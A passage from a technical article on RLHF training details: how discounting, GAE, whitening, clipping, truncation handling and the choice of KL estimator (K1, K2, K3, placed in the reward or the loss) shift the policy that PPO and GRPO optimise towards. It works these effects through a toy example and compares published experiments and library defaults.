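$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=\gamma^{T-1}r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If γ is below 1, the same log-ratio is penalised less at later tokens, so the penalties no longer sum to β times the log-ratio of the response. Discounting also shrinks the score, and more so for longer responses. At γ = 0.99, a 100-token response keeps 37% of its score and a 200-token response keeps 14%. This favours short responses when the score is positive and long ones when it is negative. The reward model's arbitrary zero point, which has no effect on $\pi^*$, therefore influences response length.

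Every response in the toy example has two tokens, so discounting changes only the balance between early and late rewards. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft value of 1.434 after A is discounted to 1.290 at the first token, and the optimal probability of A falls from 0.807 to 0.784. More samples or a better value network would not remove this shift, because discounting changes the objective.

Practitioners avoid it by setting γ to 1. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* when they rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation experiment with open models. The documentation of three open-source libraries gives the same default in 2026: TRL (Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*), OpenRLHF (*RL Training Guide*) and verl (its list of settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*).

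### Generalized advantage estimation

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), weights the value network's one-step prediction errors δ as follows:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

V is 0 after the last token, and we assume γ = 1 from here on. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the return actually received minus V(s_t). With λ = 0, only the first temporal-difference error remains, and the network's prediction replaces all rewards after the next token. Values of λ between 0 and 1 trade noise in the actual returns against error in the network's predictions.

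If the network's predictions are exact, λ introduces no bias. The half-trained policy in the toy example picks A with probability 0.6 and c after A with probability 0.8. The exact values are 0.824 before the first token and 1.407 after A, so the first error for A is −0.182 + 1.407 − 0.824 = 0.401, which is A's true advantage. The second error is 0.123 if c follows and −0.491 if d follows, which average to zero at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average estimate for A is therefore 0.401, whatever weight λ gives the second error.

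Now suppose the network predicts 0 everywhere. The formula reduces to

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l\,r_{t+l}$$

and λ acts as a discount factor. At λ = 0.95, the final score reaches a token 100 steps earlier multiplied by $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, while that token's own KL charge arrives in full. A summary in the logs of Huang and colleagues scored 4.50. At a distance of 100 steps, 0.027 of that would remain. With their β of 0.05, a token that the policy has made 70% more likely than it was under the reference model pays the same amount in penalty. Their summaries have at most 53 tokens, so even the first token would receive about 7% of the score.

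The effect on the policy can be large. Suppose the two choices in the toy example are separated by 99 tokens over which the policy has no choice. With exact returns, the optimal probability of A is still 0.807. With a value function of 0 and λ = 0.95, training would settle at 0.502, almost where it started. Here a departure from the reference model does need enough reward from nearby tokens to offset its penalty, as *PageLLM* claims. This happens because the value network doesn't predict the later score and λ is below 1. A penalty applied at the last token would also shrink, along with the score, in the advantage estimate for the first choice.

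A real value network learns, but its training targets are built in the same way. If λ = 0.95 and its predictions start at 0, its first target for a state 100 tokens before the end is again about 0.6% of the score. If the network fits its targets exactly, each round carries the score about 20 tokens further back. The bias should therefore fade, but in a response of several thousand tokens this takes many rounds, and the policy changes in the meantime.

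### PPO on long chains of reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied the problem in a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mainly on competition mathematics, and a program gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They first set λ = 0.95 and initialised the value network from a reward model, both of which were common in RLHF. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

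They blamed both the fading of the final reward at λ = 0.95 and the initialisation of the value network from the reward model. Training uses only the reward model's output at the end token, and the outputs at earlier tokens tend to be low because the text is incomplete. For one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end token. A value network that starts with such outputs makes predictions that rise at most tokens, and GAE counts each rise as an advantage. If the prediction rises by g per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 adds nearly 20g to the advantage estimate for an early token and less for a late one.

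Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their advantages and argue that it made the model favour early tokens, and hence short responses. Their argument is incomplete, because a bias shared by every token the policy could choose in a given state would not change the expected gradient. The harm must therefore come from differences between choices, such as between ending the response and continuing it. Huang and colleagues, whose responses were far shorter, used the same initialisation and credit it with better early updates.

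Before RL, Yuan and colleagues trained the value network on responses from a frozen policy with λ = 1, so that it learned to predict the returns that policy received. After this pretraining, the collapse in length no longer occurred. During RL, they kept λ = 1 for the value network's targets and used a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO answered 5.6% of questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination correctly, and the revised version answered 41.9%. The jump from 5.6% to 49.0% in the paper's introduction compares runs with different length limits.

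They also varied the policy's λ while holding the value network's at 1:

| λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The unbiased estimate, λ = 1, performed worst. It gives every token in a long response an advantage estimate that includes the full randomness of the outcome, and for a given amount of training, a little bias hurt performance less than that noise. It is harder to say how much the separate λ for the value network contributed. The run without it has the same mathematics scores as the run with λ = 1 throughout, which suggests that it also used λ = 1 for both networks and so did not test a value network trained at λ = 0.95.

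The paper gives a proof that any value function can be used in the policy's gradient estimate without adding bias. The proof holds for the value subtracted at the current state, which is the same for every next token. When λ is below 1, however, the estimate also contains predictions for later states, which depend on the token chosen. An inaccurate value network therefore does bias the gradient, which is why the pretraining matters. The runs used β = 0, so they show how a score propagates back through a long response, but not how it balances against KL penalties.

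### Whitening and clipping

Whitening a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The effect on the objective depends on which numbers the code whitens.

Huang and colleagues whiten the advantages in each minibatch, and verl's GAE function also whitens them. Dividing all the advantages by their standard deviation changes the size of the step but not its direction. Subtracting their mean has almost no effect on the expected gradient, for the same reason that subtracting a value function has none. At $\pi^*$, with an exact value function, every advantage is zero, so the updates should shrink to zero as the policy approaches it. But late in training, whitening scales up whatever remains, which is mostly estimation error, to a standard deviation of 1, and the policy keeps moving around the optimum unless the learning rate falls. Huang and colleagues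 lower the learning rate linearly over the run, while verl keeps it constant by default.

A second kind of whitening works on the per-token rewards, scores and penalties together. Huang and colleagues copied this optional step from the code of Ziegler and colleagues, which divides by the standard deviation σ but restores the mean μ afterwards:

$$r_t'=\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu=\frac{r_t}{\sigma}+\mu\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

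The first term rescales the score and the penalty alike, which does not move the optimum. The second adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to every token's reward. Ziegler and colleagues generated outputs of a fixed length, so this term added the same total to each output and did not move the optimum either. When lengths vary and the code leaves out the padding after the end token, the total depends on length, so the term favours either longer or shorter outputs. Suppose a minibatch holds 50-token summaries that all score 4.5, ignoring the penalties. Then μ is 0.09, σ is 0.63, and the second term subtracts 0.053 from each token's reward. With β = 0.05, each additional token would roughly halve a summary's weight in the optimal policy.

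Huang and colleagues found that this whitening made summaries shorter and that GPT-3.5, their judge, preferred them less often. At matched lengths, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. They don't explain the shortening. Whitening penalises each token when the average reward is positive and σ is below 1, which is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't isolate this effect.

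Whitening the score alone, before subtracting the penalty, changes the objective even when all responses have the same length. OpenRLHF offers this as an option, using a running mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the optimum, but dividing by the standard deviation σ with β fixed shifts it as much as multiplying β by σ would, and σ depends on the policy. In the toy example with β = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.866 under the reference model, so whitening widens the gap between "A c" and its rivals from 2 to 2.31 and raises the optimal probability of "A c" from 0.711 to 0.770. As the policy writes "A c" more often, its scores vary less, so σ falls and the gap widens further. If the code keeps recomputing σ from the current policy's responses, the probability settles at 0.810.

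OpenRLHF also clips raw scores to between −10 and 10 by default. Two responses that score 11 and 12 then both count as 10, and the optimal policy splits probability between them in the same ratio as the reference model. This can matter in practice, because the largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained gave top scores of about 11.75. Which responses are clipped depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Clipping gives little protection against exploitation of the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, they got gibberish that scored about 8, which is below the limit.

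### Averaging over tokens or responses

The policy gradient is a sum over the tokens of a response, averaged over responses. Code often divides by a number of tokens as well. One of verl's modes matches the formula by summing over each response's tokens and then averaging over responses. The default mode divides the sum over the whole batch by the number of tokens in the batch. All responses in the batch share that divisor, so with large batches it changes the step size but barely changes the direction. A third mode divides each response's sum by that response's length before averaging, which can change the policy that training ends with.

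Suppose the algorithm multiplies each response's whole penalised return by the gradient of its log-probability, divides by its length T, and subtracts no baseline. Training comes to rest when the penalised return per token is the same for all responses. Calling that common value k, so that the penalised return of each response equals kT, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-kT}{\beta}\right)$$

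Dividing the objective by length in effect subtracts k from a response's score for each token. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives a one-token and a two-token response equal probability. If both score 2, $\pi^*$ keeps them at 50% each, while the optimal policy for the length-divided objective gives the short one 82%. If both score −2, that policy gives the short one 23%, because a longer response spreads the negative score over more tokens. If both score 0, the short one stays at 50%.

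An accurate baseline removes most of this. Every advantage is zero at $\pi^*$, and dividing by length leaves it zero, so $\pi^*$ remains a stationary point. Length still affects how the policy gets there. If a 50-token and a 200-token response have the same advantage, each token of the short one gets four times the weight, so the policy moves more strongly towards the short response when the advantage is +1 and less strongly away from the long one when it is −1. If training stops early or the value network is poor, good responses may end up shorter, and bad ones longer, than they would under the sequence-level objective.

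### Truncated responses

Huang and colleagues stop sampling at 53 tokens, so a response that reaches the limit may lack an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. They train the reward model only on EOS tokens, so its output at any other token is not a meaningful score. Their "EOS trick" gives every response without an EOS token a constant score of −1. Human-written summaries score 0 on average after their normalisation. At β = 0.05, a gap of 1 multiplies a truncated response's optimal weight by $e^{-20}$, about two billionths, so the constant score nearly prohibits truncated responses.

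The length limit also changes what counts as a response. All texts that share the same first 53 tokens and continue past them become one outcome, whose probability is the product of those 53 token probabilities. The log-ratios still add up to the log-ratio of that outcome, so the identity for the total still holds. However, the objective is now for a task in which the text has to end within the limit. The code must also exclude any tokens sampled after the end token, since they aren't part of the response. verl masks them.

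The libraries treat truncation differently. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of a truncated response but leaves the setting off by default. OpenRLHF can replace the score with a negative constant, which discourages truncation more reliably than subtracting 1, because a high score may still be high after the subtraction. It can also multiply the score by a factor between 0 and 1, but this rewards truncation when the score is negative, since a factor of 0.5 turns −2 into −1. OpenRLHF's guide also describes a softer penalty that begins before the length limit and so penalises length directly.

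### Log-ratios reused over several updates

The log-ratios recorded for a batch go out of date as PPO takes several steps on it. The reward function in verl, for example, uses the log-probabilities of the policy that generated the responses, $\pi_{old}$. On the first step this is exact. On later steps the recorded reward for a token omits the change in its log-probability since then:

$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{ref}}=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{old}}{\pi_{ref}}-\beta\log\rho_t$$

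Here $\rho_t$ is PPO's ratio of new to old probability. If the half-trained policy raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.72, the recorded reward stays at −0.182 when it should be −0.365. The recorded penalty is too small for tokens that are becoming more likely, so the policy tends to overshoot.

Clipping keeps the error small. With the usual limit of 0.2, it removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once the ratio reaches 1.2. The omitted term is then 0.182β, or 0.009 at β = 0.05. This is a typical size rather than a strict bound, because updates for other tokens can push the ratio past the limit. The next batch recomputes the log-ratios, which corrects the overshoot. At $\pi^*$, with exact values, the advantages are zero, so there is no overshoot. Reusing a batch therefore biases individual updates but does not move the optimum.

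Huang et al. and Hugging Face both make four passes over each batch. verl makes one pass, but it splits a batch of 1,024 into four minibatches of 256, so its last three updates also use log-ratios computed before the first update.

The log-probabilities can be inconsistent even before the first update. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a different log-probability on each pass. This makes the penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratios away from 1 before the policy has changed, so Huang and colleagues switch dropout off. OpenRLHF describes a similar mismatch between the fast software that samples responses and the software that trains on them. It offers a correction that reweights tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities, but by default it limits the weights to between 0.5 and 5, which leaves some bias for the tokens where the mismatch is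 greatest.

### Adjusting β towards a target

A fixed β sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence but doesn't limit the total divergence. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, with β fixed at 0.05, ended at divergences of around 50 and 85. A divergence of 85 gives a penalty of 4.25 points, which the gain in the reward model's scores more than offset. Both runs succeeded as optimisation, since their penalised reward was higher than that of the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

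The adaptive controller fixes the amount and lets the price move. verl implements the rule from Ziegler and colleagues as

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{target}}-1,\;-0.2,\;0.2\right),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\frac{e\,n}{H}\right)$$

where n is the number of steps since the last adjustment and H is a horizon that sets the speed. If the measured divergence is 50% over the target, the clip reduces the error to 0.2. With H = 10,000, and n counting the 1,024 responses of a batch, β then rises by 2%.

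If β settles, the result is $\pi^*$ for the β that makes its divergence equal to the target. In the toy example, a target of 0.1 gives β = 2.16 and a probability of 0.457 for "A c". If every score were doubled, the controller would double β and reach the same policy. Any fixed rescaling of the score, including the one from whitening, therefore leaves the result unchanged, and the choice of target determines the trade-off between score and divergence.

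The adaptive controller is no longer a common default. Hugging Face's documentation for an early version of TRL shows it switched on, with a starting β of 0.2 and a target of 6. TRL's current PPO settings have no option for it. OpenRLHF uses it only if the user sets a target. verl supports both fixed and adaptive controllers, with fixed as the default and a preset target of 0.1. Targets of 6 and 0.1 are comparable only if both refer to whole responses, since a per-token average of 0.1 would add up to 5 over a 50-token response.

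These are the 2026 defaults that bear most directly on the sequence objective:

| Setting | Hugging Face (TRL) | OpenRLHF | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ in GAE | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty in the reward | on | on | off |
| β in the reward | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 if switched on |
| Adaptive β | not available | only with a target | off |

TRL's PPO trainer, now in an experimental part of the library, uses settings close to those of Huang and colleagues. Its λ of 0.95 suits their 53-token summaries better than long reasoning responses. The other two libraries use λ = 1, which makes the gradient noisier but prevents errors in the value network from biasing its expected value. verl's defaults don't include a KL penalty in the loss either, so PPO maximises only the expected score, and the objective doesn't involve the reference model.

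## The KL penalty in the reward and in the loss

PPO-based RLHF normally puts the log-ratio in the reward, as a plain number. The alternative is to put an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the training loss, where the software differentiates it along with everything else. GRPO made this placement popular. For each prompt it samples G responses and maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big]$$

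Here $T_i$ is the length of response i, and $A_i$ is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. $\hat D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence at one token. The two placements generally give different gradients, even though their code can differ by a single instruction that blocks differentiation.

### Three estimates of one divergence

An exact KL divergence at a token needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. Most systems estimate it from the one token that the policy sampled. Write ℓ for that token's log-ratio, so that $e^{-\ell}=\pi_{ref}/\pi$. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, proposed three estimates in a blog post:

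$$K1=\ell,\qquad K2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad K3=\ell+e^{-\ell}-1$$

K1 is the log-ratio, and its average under the policy is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average, because the average of $\pi_{ref}/\pi$ under the policy is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1. K3 is also never negative, since $e^{-\ell}$ is at least $1 - \ell$. K2 has a different average, but it is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar.

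The half-trained policy from the toy example chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The estimates at the first token are as follows.

| Estimate | If A | If B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0.199 |
| K2 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 | 0.004 |
| K3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 | 0.005 |

K3 has the correct average and fluctuates about 36 times less than K1. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO uses K3 because it has lower variance and is never negative, and both properties help to stabilise training. K3 is clearly the better way to measure the divergence, but training uses the gradient.

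### Why the gradient can be wrong when the estimate is right

As with the penalised return, the parameters θ affect both the value of an estimate $\hat K$ and how often the policy produces each outcome, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat K]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla_\theta\hat K]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi]$$

Automatic differentiation of a loss computed from sampled tokens gives only the first term, because it treats the samples as fixed. Putting the penalty in the reward gives only the second term, because the code treats the penalty as a constant. For a single token, the three estimates behave as follows.

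- The gradient of K1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average. The second term is then the whole gradient, so K1 in the reward is exact.
- The gradient of K2 is $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, whose average is the correct KL gradient. K2 in the loss works even though K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.
- The gradient of K3 is $(1-\pi_{ref}/\pi)\nabla\log\pi$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest averages to $-\sum\pi_{ref}\nabla\log\pi$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$. K3 in the loss therefore penalises the divergence taken in the opposite direction.

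(The literature is inconsistent about names. Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$ the reverse KL, while most other papers call it the forward KL.)

In the toy example, suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the first token. The table gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to this parameter, counting only the first token's own divergence. A positive number means the penalty pulls the probability of A back towards 0.5.

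| Penalty | A at 0.6 | A at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss (correct) | 0.097 | 0.140 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.310 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, K3 in the loss has almost the same effect as the correct penalty, but when the policy is further away, K3 pulls it toward the reference more than three times as strongly as the correct penalty does.

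K3 in the reward has the wrong sign, so the penalty on a token's own choice pushes the policy away from the reference model. The penalty is 0.016 for A and 0.027 for B, which discourages B, the token that the policy has already made rarer. As B becomes rarer still, $\pi_{ref}/\pi$ grows and so does the penalty, so the push is weak at first and then strong.

The product rule also suggests a fix, putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. For K3 at 0.6, this gives −0.003 + 0.100 = 0.097, the correct value.

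Tang and Munos point out that the regularising effect of K3 in the loss is accidental. The term $e^{-\ell}-1$ is meant to reduce variance. Its average is zero, so multiplying it by any constant λ would leave the estimate unbiased but would multiply the gradient above by λ, and at λ = 0 the penalty would vanish. The estimate's lower variance also does not carry over to its gradient. At the first token, the gradient of K3 has a standard deviation of 0.041, against 0.030 for K2.

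### What the opposite direction changes

For a single choice, the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$ also has a formula, which Tang and Munos take from earlier work:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)}$$

The constant λ* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under $\pi^*$, probability falls exponentially as the reward falls, whereas with the KL in the opposite direction it falls only in inverse proportion to the gap between λ* and the reward. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two final tokens with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.05, $\pi^*$ would sample the lower-reward token about twice in a billion draws, and the policy with the opposite KL would sample it 2.4% of the time.

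Which behaviour is better depends on whether the reward model is right about the worse token. If the token does lead to an answer that nobody wants, 2.4% is a high failure rate. If the reward model underrates the token, the remaining probability keeps it in the samples.

### The penalties on later tokens

In a response of many tokens, a penalty in the loss can also leave out part of the gradient. Using K1 in the reward, with each token credited with everything that follows, gives the exact gradient of the sequence-level divergence, as the derivation for the per-token reward showed. K2 can be applied to a response in two ways:

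$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_t\ell_t\Big)^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t\tfrac12\ell_t^2$$

Differentiating the first gives the response's total log-ratio times the gradient of its total log-probability, which equals the full gradient on average. Differentiating the second gives $\sum_t\ell_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which weights each token's gradient by that token's log-ratio alone, whereas the sequence gradient weights it by the sum of the log-ratios from that token on. The token-level loss therefore omits each token's effect on the text that follows and, through it, on later penalties.

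This error makes training in the toy example settle at a probability of 0.853 for A instead of 0.807. For a given policy over the later tokens, the log-odds between two openings are too high by exactly the difference in their later KL divergence, whatever β is. The error can therefore become very large in long responses. If one opening leads to 1,000 tokens that each have a KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference, and another leads to text that matches the reference, the error adds 10 to the log-odds of the first opening, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

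If all openings lead to equal later divergence from the reference, the omitted terms cancel and the token-level loss is exact. The error therefore depends on how much later divergence varies with earlier choices, not on length alone.

K3 in the loss has this omission and also reverses the direction of the KL. Its average gradient isn't the gradient of the sequence-level $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$ either, because the code samples the preceding text from the policy instead of the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that it does not match even part of the gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. In the toy example with β = 1, exact training with each option would end at the following probabilities.

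| Penalty | A | c after A | "A c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.807 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| K2 in the loss, per token | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.752 |
| K3 in the loss, per token | 0.779 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K3 in the reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row is $\pi^*$, but the next two are less bad than they look. The K3 row has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the reference model, compared with 0.47 for $\pi^*$. If we raised β until the optimal policy also had a divergence of 0.32, that policy would produce "A c" with probability 0.632, and with K3 in the loss the probability is 0.630. So in this small problem, using K3 in the loss mainly has the same effect as raising β.

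Applying K3 to a whole response can make $e^{-\ell}$ enormous, because $\ell$ is then the log-ratio summed over all the response's tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) encountered this problem with diffusion language models, which fill in a text's tokens in parallel rather than from left to right. It instead uses K2 on an estimate of the whole sequence's log-ratio, and found that K2 allowed stable learning in a comparison on Sudoku puzzles.

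### Small and large divergences

Tang and Munos tested these predictions first on a problem with 100 possible outcomes, where they could compute the right answer. They started the policy away from a target and tried to reduce the KL divergence between the two. K1 in the loss made the divergence grow, probably because the updates averaged zero and let the parameters drift at random. K3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did.

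They then added random rewards and measured the policy's distance to $\pi^*$. With the correct gradient, the remaining distance shrank as they drew more samples per update, but with K3 in the loss it levelled off because the policy was converging to the optimum for the opposite KL direction.

Their results on a real task were different. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and rewarded answers that matched the known ones. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct estimate gave similar curves of reward against KL divergence. K1 in the loss did worst, reaching the same reward only at a higher divergence. The researchers suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. In the toy example, the gradients are similarly close, at 0.100 and 0.097, when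 A is at 0.6.

To test large divergences, they used the distillation experiment described earlier, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learns to match a 70-billion-parameter one. K3 in the token-level loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

This experiment shows that the errors matter when the policy is far from its reference, but RLHF starts with the two equal. Whether the policy stays close enough for the errors not to matter depends on β and on the length of training. The policy had clearly moved too far in the two runs where Huang and colleagues saw KL divergences of around 50 and 85 over summaries of at most 53 tokens.

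### Four configurations compared

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They tested K1 and K3, but not K2, in both the reward and the loss. They began with a model of binary sequences small enough that they could compute the exact gradient. Only K1 in the reward had a gradient bias near zero, and K3 in the reward had the largest bias.

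They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses per problem from the current policy and compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | partly reversed | partial or complete collapse at every β |
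| K3 in the loss | opposite direction, per token | stable |

K1 in the loss destabilised Llama at every β except 0.1. Where training remained stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty, as the theory predicts. The instability probably comes from noise. The gradient of K1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, which does not shrink even when the policy equals the reference, so a larger β adds more noise without restraining the policy. Training collapsed with K3 in the reward, which fits the runaway effect described above.

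K1 in the reward gave both models higher accuracy than K3 in the loss, the other stable configuration. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the relative gain was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%), so the experiments don't show that the benefit of K1 in the reward lies mainly outside the training domain.

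The researchers also trained Qwen with each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct for K3 as well as K1. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on the science questions. This supports the view that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimate.

A weaker penalty may also explain part of the advantage of K1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues compare configurations at the same β, and a lower β gives better results for both stable configurations. In the toy example, K3 in the loss restrains the policy more than K1 in the reward does at the same β. This may also hold for language models, since the policies that Shah and colleagues trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$, and kept more entropy.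 They say that these measurements don't directly explain the difference in performance. A comparison at equal divergence would help settle the matter. The closest thing to one is the MATH experiment by Tang and Munos, in which the two configurations hardly differed.

Both studies used rewards that a program can verify, not reward models trained on human preferences. Training without any KL penalty did best in another experiment by Shah and colleagues, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. With a learned reward, however, a weaker penalty also gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors, so the configurations could rank differently in RLHF.

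### The case for the loss

One defence of K3 in the loss is that penalising the KL in the opposite direction is a legitimate choice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues noticed in 2025 that K3 in the loss penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$, and discussed it as one of several designs for regularisation. Tang and Munos made the same observation but call it a bug. K3 in the loss is an error if the aim is to maximise the sequence objective, but if the aim is a model that performs well, the best direction for the penalty is an empirical question.

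*EMA Policy Gradient* offers some evidence for the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine, and replaces the fixed reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy. It computes the KL divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and estimates the remainder from one more sample, so either direction gets a correct token-level gradient. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 42.3% with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{ref}\|\pi)$ and 36.4% with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$. Adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens raised the second figure to 42.5%. The opposite direction seems to have helped by keeping the policy's entropy higher, which other methods can also do.

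The paper also argues for leaving out the later log-ratios, because chains of thought are long and verifiable rewards are reliable, so penalising every token for the divergence of everything after it does not help. One plausible reason is that the later log-ratios add noise. With K1 in the reward, the update for the first token of a 1,000-token response is multiplied by the sum of 1,000 noisy log-ratios, whereas a token-level loss multiplies it by one number. As with λ in advantage estimation, training may be faster with an update that is biased but less noisy.

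There is little evidence for this argument, though. The paper compares GRPO, which averaged 31.2% on the search questions, with WARP, an earlier method that applies a sequence-level penalty and averaged 10.6%. WARP also uses a moving reference model, so the two methods differ in more than the KL term. The full sequence gradient worked better in Tang and Munos's distillation experiment, which is evidence against the argument, but the experiment's only goal was to reduce the divergence.

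### When the algorithm rescales the reward

Moving the penalty into the reward is straightforward in PPO, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can change the penalty's strength. Suppose every response to a prompt is correct and scores 1. Without a penalty in the reward, all the advantages are zero. With one, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard size. β cancels out, so the penalty has the same effect on that prompt at β = 0.001 as at β = 1.

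*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general case for rewards of 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the algorithm maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ for each prompt instead of $p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. This weights the gradient of $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when 1% are. Adding the KL penalty before the division changes the standard deviation and therefore the objective. The paper reports that training collapses in this setup.

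They instead compute the advantages from the scores alone and then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token on. This restores the penalties on later tokens that the token-level loss leaves out, without a value network. They report that in their main large-model setting the method improved pass@16, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. The policy also stayed closer to the reference and kept more entropy than with the usual penalties in the loss.

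Their result is consistent with the success of K1 in the reward in *A Comedy of Estimators*, where the main comparison uses a method that subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In both papers, the sum of later log-ratios works when it is not rescaled. Even then, the version by Yao and colleagues does not maximise the sequence objective, because the weight on the scores still varies between prompts, while the weight on the penalty does not. In effect, β is smaller for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

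### Responses from an older policy

The averages above are over responses sampled from the current policy. When an algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch, the responses come from $\pi_{old}$, and the average of K3 over them is no longer the current policy's KL divergence. Weighting each token's K3 term by PPO's ratio $\rho_t=\pi/\pi_{old}$ corrects the average for the choice of that token.

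*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's open models, adopts this correction. It trains with GRPO and puts $\rho_t\,K3$ in the loss, with the ratio included in the differentiation. This also mends the direction of the penalty. Since the gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t\nabla\log\pi$, the product rule gives

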